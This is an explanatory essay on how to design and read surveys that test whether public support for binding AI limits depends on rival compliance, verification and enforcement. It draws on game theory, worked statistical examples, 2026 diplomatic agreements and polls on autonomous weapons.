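# Do people support binding AI limits only if rivals comply, compliance is checked and violators are punished?

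## What it means to support AI limits conditionally

A binding limit on artificial intelligence is a restriction on building or using AI that a country is legally required to follow. Examples would be a ban on weapons that choose their own targets and a cap on how powerful a model may become. Opinion polls often find majorities for such limits, but it is less clear what people are agreeing to. The same limit can be a very different policy depending on whether rival countries accept it, whether anyone can check that they comply, and whether they are punished for breaking it.

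Developers train large AI models by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Suppose the United States banned anyone in the country from training a model with more than a fixed amount of computing power. This cap could come in four versions, each adding to the one before.

1. The United States adopts the cap alone. This is a unilateral limit, meaning one that a country adopts whether or not its rivals do.
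2. China adopts the same cap. That satisfies the reciprocity condition: rival countries accept or keep the same limit.
3. Inspectors can visit data centres in both countries, or monitor them in some other way. That satisfies the verification condition: outsiders can check whether each country complies.
4. A country that breaks the cap faces trade sanctions or some other cost. That satisfies the enforcement condition: a country breaking the limit faces a penalty.

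The words "accept or keep" in the reciprocity condition cover two situations that a survey question can easily confuse, since China might agree to a cap and then break it. A respondent who reads "if China also agrees to the cap" has to guess whether China would comply. The wording "if China also keeps to the cap" tells the respondent to assume compliance, which removes much of the reason to want inspections. The enforcement condition concerns penalties on countries, so it doesn't cover the fine that a US law would presumably impose on an American company for training too large a model. Such a fine would do nothing to deter the Chinese government.

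### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose pollsters ask Americans about the cap in two versions, one for the United States alone and one that China joins, and find more support when China joins. A newspaper might report that Americans back an AI cap if China does too. That could mean any of the following:

- People support the cap more when China joins.
- A majority supports the cap only when China joins.
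- A given person supports the cap when China joins and opposes it otherwise.

Three invented polls show how the claim about a rise in support and the claim about a majority come apart.

| Invented poll | Support, US alone | Support, with China | Does support rise? | Is there a majority only with China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 65% | Yes | No |
| B | 45% | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| C | 30% | 45% | Yes | No |

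China's participation adds 10 points in both A and B, but it determines whether the cap has a majority only in B. It adds the most in C, where the cap lacks a majority with or without China. Claims about majorities therefore depend heavily on the initial level of support, which small changes in wording can move across 50%.

The claim about individuals is harder to establish. In poll A, the 10-point rise could come from 10% of people switching from no to yes when China joins, with nobody switching the other way. In that case, 55 of the 65 points of support would exist without China, and it would be misleading to say that people support the cap only if China does. But the totals would be the same if 45% switched to yes and 35% switched to no. That case is extreme, but some Americans might plausibly switch to no because they accept a law passed by Congress but reject a deal with Beijing. We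 can calculate the difference between the two groups from the poll totals, but not the size of either group.

Strictly, a person supports a limit conditionally if they support it under a stated condition but not without that condition. Comparing average support between two groups of respondents can show a rise in support or a change in the majority view, but measuring the share of people whose support is conditional requires a different survey design or further assumptions.

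### Why a citizen might care what a rival does

One reason to make support conditional is that a limit kept by one side may not work. An AI system that escapes its developers' control or helps terrorists design a pathogen could harm Americans whether it was trained in Shanghai or California. A US-only cap might lower the total risk, but it might also push researchers and investment abroad. A citizen who worries about this should want the agreement to include every country that can train such models, and might not be satisfied if only China joined.

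Some people will object to the cap as unfair even if it works. It has drawbacks, perhaps slower medical research or lost business, and they won't want to bear these while other countries don't. Their objection would weaken if China accepted a comparable burden, regardless of how that affected the overall risk.

Some people also fear giving the rival an advantage in weapons, intelligence gathering or economic power. Someone who thinks the United States is several years ahead could still accept a unilateral cap for a while, but probably not if they thought the lead was a few months.

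A person may still support limits unconditionally, because they think the most pressing danger comes from models built at home or that other countries will follow only if one goes first. They can back the US-only cap and also be glad if China joins.

### Why both countries may race

Even if both governments would rather live under the cap, they may not end up doing so. Suppose each can either keep the cap or race ahead with larger models, and the invented scores below show how much each values the result.

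| | China keeps the cap | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps the cap | US 4, China 4 | US 0, China 7 |
| US races | US 7, China 0 | US 2, China 2 |

If China keeps the cap, the United States gets 7 by racing and 4 by keeping the cap too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by keeping the cap. Racing gives the United States more in both cases, and the Chinese government faces the same numbers, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both kept the cap. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because it doesn't change any of the numbers in the table.

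The scores are based on the assumption that winning the race is worthwhile, which some people dispute. Those who think advanced AI endangers whoever builds it might value racing alone at 3 instead of 7. The United States would then do best to keep the cap if China kept it too, but it would still have to trust China to do so. If the chance that China keeps the cap is q, keeping it brings the United States 4q on average and racing brings 3q + 2(1 − q), so keeping the cap is better only when q is above two thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

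The conditions a citizen would ask for depend partly on which game they think the AI race resembles. In an assurance game, good inspections could be enough, because neither side wants to cheat once it is confident the other will comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side wants to cheat even when the other complies, so inspections need to be backed by penalties. Two people could therefore both insist on China's participation but disagree about whether penalties are necessary.

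### How detection and penalties work together

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that secretly breaks the cap while the other keeps it moves from 4 to 7. Call this gain G, so that G = 3. If inspectors catch the violation, the country ends up worse off than if it had complied, by an amount L. Let p be the chance of detection. On average, cheating then changes the country's score by

(1 − p)G − pL

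Cheating pays when this is above zero, which happens when p is below G/(G + L).

Suppose L = 9. For example, the violator might drop from 4 to 2 when the other country resumes racing, and sanctions might take away another 7. The threshold is then 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Cheating brings an average gain of 0.6 if the chance of detection is 20%, and an average loss of 0.6 if it is 30%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without catching most violations, provided that the penalty is large enough and governments believe it will follow.

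Without the sanctions, L falls to 2 and the threshold rises to 60%. If detection has no consequences, L is zero and cheating is advantageous unless detection is certain. If there is no chance of detection, no penalty will deter anyone. Between these extremes, heavier penalties can make up for weaker inspections. For example, doubling L from 9 to 18 lowers the threshold from 25% to about 14%.

For AI, the least certain number is probably G, the value of a secret lead. If that lead were worth 30 instead of 3, a penalty of 9 would deter cheating only if the chance of detection were above 77%. People who expect AI to give its first owner a decisive advantage therefore have grounds to demand much stricter inspections than people who expect a modest commercial edge.

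The calculation gives a reason to expect that the effects of inspections and penalties on public support depend on each other. A survey that proposes inspections without saying what happens to violators may therefore miss part of their appeal. But the calculation leaves out a lot, including false accusations and the possibility that a government misjudges its chance of escaping detection. Few citizens will make the calculation anyway. They may like inspections because the idea sounds responsible, or dislike them because foreign inspectors would enter American data centres too.

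### What governments had agreed by early December 2026

Two international commitments from November 2026 come closest to the subject. Neither is a binding limit, and neither contains anything like the cap.

| Condition | Trump–Xi understanding, 19 November | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Partly: both rivals took part, but their accounts differ | No: neither the US nor China signed |
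| Verification | No method announced | Partly: outside evaluation of companies' models |
| Enforcement | No penalty announced | No penalty in the text |

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year, with disputes over AI chips unresolved, as Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

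The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither joint guardrails nor a military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. So the evidence that China accepted a shared restriction comes from American officials describing a conversation. The restriction that Bessent described concerns the use of AI in war and would not limit the training of ever larger models. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). That warning makes it harder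 to read the guardrails remark as a step towards a treaty.

The two governments took a more concrete step in September, agreeing to set up an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Such a channel could let one government warn the other about an accident, but it gives neither a way to inspect anything.

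The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security offers no reciprocity to an American whose support for AI limits depends on China, or to a Chinese citizen whose support depends on the United States, because neither country signed it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine companies and nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

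The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) does somewhat better on verification. The signatories commit to following safety standards under the oversight of national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers make a weaker pledge to support outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". These commitments only cover checks on companies, and nothing in the text lets one country find out whether another is keeping its word. The Élysée's version includes verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian version of the same sentence leaves the word out.

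Signatories face no penalties for ignoring the declaration, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc also noted that there are no shared risk limits, so an evaluator who found a dangerous model would have no agreed threshold to judge it by.

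## Choosing a survey design and calculating the effect of a condition

A researcher who wants to know whether China's participation changes support for the cap has four survey designs to choose from.

| Design | What each respondent answers | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Condition built into a poll question | "Would you support a cap if China accepted the same one?" | Measuring support for one specific package |
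| Follow-up question | A question on the US cap, then "What if China accepted it too?" | Seeing which individuals change their answer |
| Split sample | Either the US cap or the US–China cap, picked at random | Measuring what one condition adds |
| Conjoint experiment | A choice between two proposals whose features all vary at random | Comparing many features at once |

Building the condition into the question is the cheapest option, and a good one when a government has already negotiated a package and wants to know whether the public will back it. It can't show what the condition adds, because nobody answers a version without it. If 60% support a cap that China also accepts, support for a US-only cap could be 30%, which would mean China's participation doubles support, or 60%, which would mean it makes no overall difference. Including more conditions makes this problem worse. Hainmueller,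 Hopkins and Yamamoto (2014), in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*, pointed out that conventional survey experiments often have a similar weakness, because when two versions differ in several ways at once, nobody can tell which difference changed people's answers.

A follow-up question supplies the missing comparison for the same people. The polling company Gallup used this format in a survey about AI weapons. In principle, it shows how many people switch to yes and how many switch to no, which poll totals can't. But respondents notice the new fact and can guess why the interviewer brought it up. Someone who would never have thought about China may decide that it ought to matter. Others will stick to their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. These pressures work in opposite directions, so it's hard to say in advance whether a follow-up question exaggerates or understates the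 effect.

Some pollsters ask the follow-up question only of people who gave a particular first answer, which biases the result in a known direction. Suppose 52% support the US cap, and if China joined, another 14% of the public would support it but 6% would stop supporting it. True support for the US–China cap is then 60%. A pollster who asks only the opponents "What if China accepted it too?" will count the 14% but miss the 6%, and so report 66%.

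Researchers can measure how much the format matters by asking a separate random group about the US–China cap alone. If 60% of that group support the cap, but 67% of people asked about it as a follow-up do, the follow-up format raises support by 7 points.

### A split sample, worked through

In a split sample, each person sees only one version, so nobody can react to the difference between the two. A computer assigns the versions at random, so the two groups should differ only by chance in age, party and every other trait. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that researchers can then interpret differences between the groups' answers as effects of the different versions, plus random noise.

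Suppose 1,000 people read about a US cap and 52% support it, while another 1,000 read about a US–China cap and 60% support it. The estimated effect of China's participation is 60 − 52 = 8 percentage points.

Another 2,000 people would give a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample. When a share p of n people say yes, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n:

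- US cap: 0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 = 0.0002496
- US–China cap: 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000 = 0.0002400

The groups are independent, so their variances add up to 0.0004896. The square root is 0.0221, so the standard error is 2.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 4.3 points, on either side of the estimate, from about 3.7 to 12.3 points.

That is good evidence that China's participation raises support, but much weaker evidence about by how much. The 95% interval for the US cap alone runs from about 49% to 55%, so China's participation might create a majority or enlarge an existing one. All these intervals cover only random sampling error. They don't account for a sample that leaves out certain kinds of people, and they would usually be wider in a real poll that weights its respondents.

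### How many people support the cap only with China?

An 8-point rise is a net change, so if some people switch to no, more than 8% of the public are conditional supporters. The poll totals still set limits on that share. We can find those limits by dividing the public into four groups according to how they would answer each version.

| | Support the US–China cap | Oppose the US–China cap | Total |
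|---|---|---|---|
| Support the US cap | a | c | 52% |
| Oppose the US cap | b | d | 48% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The share of conditional supporters is b. These people back a cap shared with China but oppose a US cap. Since a + b = 60 and a + c = 52, b = c + 8, where c is the share of people who back a US cap but reject a shared one. Because c can't be negative, b is at least 8%. Everyone in b opposes the US cap, which 52% of people back, so b is at most 48%.

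So the share of conditional supporters could be anywhere from 8% to 48%. It equals 8% only if no supporter of the US cap would switch to no because China takes part. The 48% figure is hard to believe, because every opponent of the US cap would have to switch to yes and 40% of the public would have to switch to no, leaving only 12% who support both versions.

An outside assumption can narrow the range a lot. If we are confident that at most 5% of people would reject a cap because China joined it, b lies between 8% and 13%. Breaking the results down by party can help too, without any such assumption. Suppose half the sample belongs to each of two parties:

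| | US cap | US–China cap | Smallest possible b | Largest possible b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party X | 30% | 56% | 26% | 56% |
| Party Y | 74% | 64% | 0% | 26% |
| Everyone | 52% | 60% | 13% | 41% |

The totals are the same as before, but support falls by 10 points in Party Y, so some people must have switched to no. That raises the minimum share of conditional supporters from 8% to 13% and lowers the maximum from 48% to 41%.

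To measure b more directly, researchers could ask the same people both versions several weeks apart, in random order. Some people answer an identical question differently from one month to the next, so researchers would also need a group that answers the same version twice. Otherwise they would count fickle respondents as conditional supporters.

### What people assume when they read that China has signed

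The 8-point effect may not come from the reciprocity condition alone. People who read that China has signed may also assume that someone is checking whether China complies. If they favor inspections, part of the effect comes from verification.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) studied this problem of unintended inferences in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. In their main experiment, which was about war rather than AI, they told 3,080 Americans about a country that was developing nuclear weapons, described it at random as a democracy or not, and asked whether the United States should attack it. They also asked what respondents thought ten other characteristics of the country, such as its wealth, religion and trade with the United States, had been ten years earlier. In the basic version, calling the country a democracy shifted beliefs about all ten. People pictured a richer,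 whiter, more Christian country that was more likely to be an American ally. Any of these beliefs could therefore explain part of the effect of "democracy" on support for war.

The experiment also compared three remedies.

- Telling people that the situation was general, and not about a specific country in the news, did not help.
- Stating the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences in beliefs about those features and closely related ones. It left large differences on region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
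- Describing an accident that decided whether the country was a democracy worked best. A gunman shot at the president of a fragile democracy, who either survived or died, and in the latter case the army took over. Since luck decided the outcome, respondents had less reason to infer anything else from it.

In this case, people were less willing to attack a democracy in all the versions, so the conclusion held. Unintended inferences are therefore a reason to check a result, but they don't automatically invalidate it.

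An accident of that kind would be hard to write for an AI treaty. A story in which Beijing's decision came down to a single vote might persuade people that chance decided the outcome, but it would also suggest that China was half-hearted about the treaty. Dafoe and colleagues warn that such stories can lead respondents to make other inferences, and that the results apply only to the sort of situation described. Naming China instead of "a rival country" should help a little. When the researchers named Iran in another experiment, respondents' beliefs about the country's type of government differed less between versions, though some difference remained.

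Whether the assumption about inspections is a problem depends on what the researcher wants to know. Inspectors can't enter Chinese data centres without China's agreement, so inspections could be a real consequence of its signature. A senator who wants to know how voters would respond to news that China had signed may want the estimate to include the effect of everything they infer from it. Someone who wants to separate the effect of reciprocity from that of verification has to account for the assumption. The easiest way to detect it is to ask respondents, after the main question, how likely outsiders would be to check compliance, and to compare the two groups' answers.

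### Crossing reciprocity with verification

One solution is to state the same thing about inspections in both versions, for example that no outside body will check compliance. The difference in support between the versions then measures the effect of China's participation when the cap has no inspections, but not when it has them. The statement may also make people wonder why there are no inspections.

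Crossing the two features lets the researcher test both instead of choosing one. The researcher writes all four combinations and, in this example, randomly assigns 500 people to each. In the invented results below, "inspections" means that independent inspectors check every country the cap covers.

| | No inspections | Inspections | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cap | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| US–China cap | 55% | 65% | 60% |
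| Effect of China's participation | 4 points | 12 points | 8 points |

The averages are the same as in the simple split sample, but now we can see that China's participation adds three times as much support with inspections as without them.

We can also use the table to estimate how much unintended inferences might mislead. Suppose a survey doesn't mention inspections, but 80% of people who read about the US–China cap assume there will be some, compared with 20% of those who read about the US cap. If imagined inspections affect people as much as stated ones, support would be 55 + 0.8 × 10 = 63% for the US–China cap and 51 + 0.2 × 2 = 51.4% for the US cap. The survey would find an effect of 11.6 points. If only 20% of each group assumed there would be inspections, the effect would be 5.6 points. So about half the apparent effect of reciprocity would come from the two groups' different assumptions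 about inspections.

A researcher can run both kinds of survey together. In *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) propose telling some respondents about a second feature and not others. If the effect of China's participation is 11.6 points among respondents told nothing about inspections but 4 points among those told there are none, then most of the effect depended on what people believed about inspections. The drop doesn't isolate the unintended inference, because China's participation is also worth less without inspections.

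### Why interactions need large samples

An interaction is the amount by which one feature changes the effect of another. Here it is the difference between the 12-point and 4-point effects, or 8 points. The average effect of China's participation, called its main effect, is also 8 points, but the survey measures the interaction much less precisely.

To see why, let v be the variance of a single person's answer, and treat it as equal in all four groups. The main effect is a difference between two averages of 1,000 people each, so its variance is

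v/1,000 + v/1,000 = 2v/1,000

The interaction involves four averages of 500 people each, so its variance is

v/500 + v/500 + v/500 + v/500 = 8v/1,000

The interaction estimate has four times the variance of the main effect, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4.4 points instead of 2.2. The 95% interval for the main effect is about 3.7 to 12.3 points, while the interval for the interaction is about −0.7 to 16.7 and includes zero. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, halving the interaction's standard error would take four times as many people, or 8,000.

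Interactions are often smaller than main effects, so measuring them can take far more people. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers an interaction half the size of the main effect. In our example, that would be 4 points, and measuring it with the same precision relative to its size as the main effect would take 32,000 people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction, and statistically significant estimates of the interaction would on average be more than three times too large.

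Large interactions are easier to detect. If China's participation added nothing without inspections and 16 points with them, the main effect would still be 8 points, but the interaction would be 16, and the original 2,000 people would be enough. A survey of ordinary size can therefore test whether reciprocity adds no support without verification, but it usually can't test whether reciprocity just adds somewhat less support, which seems more plausible to me.

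In the table above, the 12-point effect with inspections is statistically significant and the 4-point effect without them is not. But the two effects may not differ at all, because the interval for the difference includes zero, so these results don't show that China's participation matters only when there are inspections. The research-methods blog Data Colada lists the mistake of comparing significance instead of testing the difference among the likely reasons why so many published studies seem to find interactions. It also calculates how many more people a proper test needs. If a two-group study needed 100 people to find an effect, and a second feature reduces that effect by 70%, a four-group study needs 800 people to detect the reduction. The drop from 12 points to 4 is about that large.

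### How to read a conjoint experiment

Adding a third feature, such as penalties, would double the number of versions to eight. Conjoint experiments make this manageable. Each respondent chooses between two proposals shown side by side, then repeats the task several times with new pairs. A computer sets every feature of each proposal at random. Researchers have used this design to study climate agreements and AI regulation, and they usually report one of two numbers.

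The marginal mean of a feature is the percentage of proposals containing it that respondents choose. If respondents choose 54% of the proposals with inspections, the marginal mean of inspections is 54%. The average effect of a feature, formally the average marginal component effect, is the change in the probability that respondents choose a proposal when only that feature changes, averaged over all the other features. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) shows that randomisation lets researchers estimate this effect by subtraction. If respondents choose 46% of the proposals without inspections, the average effect of inspections is 54 − 46 = 8 percentage points.

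An average effect always depends on the starting point, called the reference level. This can mislead when researchers compare groups of respondents, as Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, showed with published studies. Take these invented marginal means:

| Who accepts the cap | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| US alone | 40% | 50% |
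| US and China | 55% | 45% |
| All countries with advanced AI | 55% | 55% |

Democrats and Republicans choose the worldwide cap equally often. Its effect is 15 points among Democrats and 5 among Republicans when the reference level is the US-only cap, but zero among Democrats and 10 points among Republicans when it is the US–China cap. A researcher could therefore report that either party is more supportive of a worldwide cap just by changing the reference level. Marginal means are safer for comparing how much groups like a feature because they don't depend on a reference level.

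The average effect also depends on how often the other features appear. In the two-by-two example, China's participation added 4 points without inspections and 12 with them. The average is 8 points if half the proposals include inspections, 11.2 if 90% do, and 4.8 if 10% do. *Conjoint Controversy* (Imai, 2020) advised researchers not to make all versions equally common without a good reason. The right frequencies for AI treaties are hard to know because no country has presented one to the public.

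### Why winning 54% of choices is not 54% support

In a forced choice between two proposals, one always wins, so the average choice rate is 50% whether people support both or oppose both. If the whole public opposed every limit on AI but disliked limits with inspections slightly less, those limits could still win 54% of the time. People can also support the options they choose less often. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey on AI regulation in seven countries in which even these options received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

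Proposals with inspections beat proposals without them more than 54% of the time, because the 54% also counts pairs in which both proposals have inspections. If half of all proposals include inspections, a proposal with inspections faces another one with them half the time, and exactly half the proposals in those pairs win. Proposals with inspections must therefore win 58% of their contests against proposals without them, because the average of 50 and 58 is 54.

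In a careful conjoint study, respondents also either say whether they would support each proposal or rate it on a scale. Without these answers, the results can show which features make a limit more attractive, but not whether the public wants one.

### Can a conjoint experiment reveal what the majority prefers?

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, argue that political scientists often read average effects as majority preferences, and that the two can point in opposite directions. They use an example with five voters and candidates of different sexes and parties, which Imai reproduces. It works just as well with AI treaties. Here are five citizens' rankings of four proposals:

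| Rank | Citizens 1, 2 and 3 | Citizens 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | US and China, inspections | US alone, no inspections |
| 2 | US and China, no inspections | US and China, no inspections |
| 3 | US alone, inspections | US alone, inspections |
| 4 | US alone, no inspections | US and China, inspections |

Citizens 1, 2 and 3 care most about China's participation and mildly prefer inspections. Citizens 4 and 5 want above all to avoid inspections. If two proposals differ only in whether they include inspections, the one with inspections wins by three votes to two. Overall, proposals with inspections win three of the four possible contests against proposals without them.

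The average effect of inspections is the difference in vote share between the proposals with them and those without. Each proposal meets the other three, and five people vote each time, so a proposal can win up to 15 votes. The two proposals with inspections get 9 and 5 votes, or 14 out of 30. The two without them get 10 and 6, or 16 out of 30. Inspections therefore have an average effect of −2/30, or about −6.7 percentage points, although most people want them. Much of the reason is that when a US cap with inspections meets a US–China cap without them, all five people vote for the US–China cap, three of them because they care more about China than about inspections.

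Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2022) defend the average effect in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes*. Real candidates differ in many ways at once, so it matters how strongly voters feel about each feature, as well as which option they prefer. Most voters might prefer a right-handed candidate, other things being equal, but almost nobody would vote on that basis. The average effect of right-handedness would therefore be close to zero, which is the useful answer for predicting an election. They show that the average effect of a feature equals the expected change in a candidate's vote share in an election that resembles the experiment. Of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87% used vote shares, or the equivalent for individual voters, as a key outcome.

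The two sides agree about the mathematics. As Imai put it, they still dispute which quantity is useful for a given purpose. Bansak and colleagues also tell researchers not to infer from a positive effect that most voters prefer the feature, and they suggest that a direct question may be a better way to find out how many do. Some recent studies include this warning. For example, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) reports both average effects and marginal means and notes that neither measures majority preference.

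I think the critics' warning matters more for AI limits than for elections. A government will probably present the public with one treaty to accept or reject, so there may be no rival treaty to compare it with and no vote share to predict. The most relevant conjoint result would then be how many people say they would support each complete proposal. Even that result would only give a range for the number of conditional supporters, as in a split sample.

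## Testing what happens when a rival builds AI weapons

The oldest tests of whether support for AI limits depends on rivals complying come from surveys about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Researchers usually test whether people who don't want the US military to build such weapons change their minds once another country is building them.

### An early dispute about what such surveys measure

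In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans how they felt about autonomous weapons, without mentioning what other countries were doing. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 55% to 26%, and 18% were unsure. These results mattered to campaigners for a ban because the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war, appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies.

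Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was. Asked a plain question, 48% of his respondents opposed the weapons and 38% favoured them, a similar result. However, he used a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the public. Support was higher among respondents who read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, he wrote in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), a reply to Carpenter's criticism of his experiment. He later described a similar effect to students, saying that moral qualms "go away" when people learn that US adversaries are already developing and deploying the weapons, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

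Carpenter objected that Horowitz had listed only advantages. If he had described robots malfunctioning or killing civilians, support would presumably have fallen. She also argued that the experiment showed what people would accept for practical reasons rather than what their conscience tells them. She preferred to ask a plain question and let people explain their answers in their own words.

Horowitz replied that no question is neutral, and that a person who opposes autonomous weapons in a survey may just oppose weapons in general. He added that most people have thought little about the subject, so their views will depend on how politicians present it. He had left out the weapons' drawbacks because Carpenter had already found opposition, which made arguments in favour of the weapons the harder test. In a comment under Horowitz's post, Carpenter accepted survey experiments as a method but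 still denied that his results had any bearing on the public conscience.

Horowitz's method is the right one for testing the reciprocity condition, because a survey can't show whether people's views depend on a rival's behaviour if it leaves that behaviour out. But Carpenter's complaint about one-sidedness also applies to later surveys, which describe rivals building weapons and never describe them agreeing to stop. The two effects may differ in size. Many Americans probably assume that China is already working on autonomous weapons, so reading that it is may not change their answers much. A credible promise to stop would be more surprising and could have a larger effect.

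### Two polls, seven years apart

In August 2018 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 adult internet users, "Should AI technologies be developed for warfare?" It then repeated the question, adding "if we know adversaries already are developing them". Brookings weighted the answers by age, gender and region.

Gallup and the nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed 3,128 US adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. They asked about the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and then about the same policy if other nations developed the weapons first (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*).

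| Poll | Question | Support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings, 2018 | No mention of rivals | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| | Adversaries are developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| Gallup, 2025 | No mention of rivals | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| | Other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rises by almost the same amount in both polls, 15 points in the 2018 Brookings poll and 14 in the 2025 Gallup poll, but it becomes a majority only in the Gallup poll. The different starting levels, 30% and 39%, aren't evidence of a trend, because "AI technologies" for warfare could include software for planning supply routes, and far more people in the Brookings poll were unsure.

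Surveys that ask the same questions each time give better evidence about trends, and one of them found the opposite. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked the same questions of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Average support for autonomous weapons fell from 2.20 to 2.03 on a four-point scale. But the 2020 average was 2.31 when the question was about a mission highly important to national security. So people may be more accepting of these weapons whenever they seem necessary, and a rival's weapons may be just one reason they seem necessary.

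### Did the same people answer both questions?

Brookings numbers its two questions 9 and 10 in one questionnaire and mentions no random split, so the same people presumably answered both. Vigers and Lall describe a shift in opinion when Americans consider other nations going first. It sounds like they also asked a follow-up question, although they don't state the design.

Gallup's 14-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance under either design. Even if Gallup had given each version of the question to half the sample, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be only about 3.5 points, before allowing for weighting. A bigger problem is that asking a follow-up question can itself influence the answers. Without a split sample, the rise shows that people say they would change their minds, but it is a less reliable measure of how much support would differ between a public that had heard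 about rival weapons and one that hadn't.

Gallup probably put the second question to everyone, including people who already supported the weapons. Leaving those people out would have inflated the rise in support. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. If existing supporters hadn't answered again, almost the entire 14-point gain in overall support would have had to come from people moving straight from not supporting the weapons to strongly supporting them. It's more likely that some lukewarm supporters came to support the weapons strongly.

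Opposition fell from 48% to 32%, so at least 16% of the public, or a third of the original opponents, stopped opposing the weapons. The number is higher if other people started opposing them, perhaps because rival weapons made them worry about an arms race. In the Brookings poll, where opposition started at 39%, at least 14% of the public, or slightly more than a third of the original opponents, stopped opposing the weapons.

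Almost a third of Americans still opposed the weapons when other nations had them, so the Axios headline goes too far if it suggests that opposition collapses. Gallup's question was also about other nations, not China. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how stable such attitudes are depends partly on moral conviction and on whether people object to the weapons themselves or to their results. Someone who opposes the weapons because they might start an arms race could well reconsider once the race has begun, but a person who believes that a machine should never decide to kill has little reason to change their mind because China has built one.

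It is also unclear what people who support "developing" a weapon want to do with it. In February 2026, only 21% of Americans wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research but not deploy them, according to *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Yet 71% agreed that the country should research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. That question mentioned both enemies and a defensive purpose, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to support. Still, some of the 53% in the Gallup poll may want a weapon in reserve and be happy with an agreement that nobody use it.

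### Support for weapons rises, but support for limits doesn't fall

The most useful experiment on the reciprocity condition measured support for both AI weapons and limits on them. In *AI on the Battlefield?*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and tested how support changed when people were told that rivals or allies were already developing lethal autonomous weapons. This information raised support for the weapons but had no detectable effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

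One person can hold both views. Suppose the public consists of three groups:

| Invented group | Share of public | Build, no news about rivals? | Build if rivals are building? | Agreement limiting everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always build | 35% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Build only if rivals do | 20% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never build | 45% | No | No | Yes |
| Total support | 100% | 35% | 55% | 65% |

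News that a rival is building AI weapons raises support for building them from 35% to 55%, while support for an agreement to limit them is 65% with or without the news. A pollster who asked only about building after the news might assume that everyone who said yes would reject a limit, and so estimate support for the agreement at no more than 45%. That would be 20 points too low, because the 20% who would build the weapons only in response to a rival also support the agreement.

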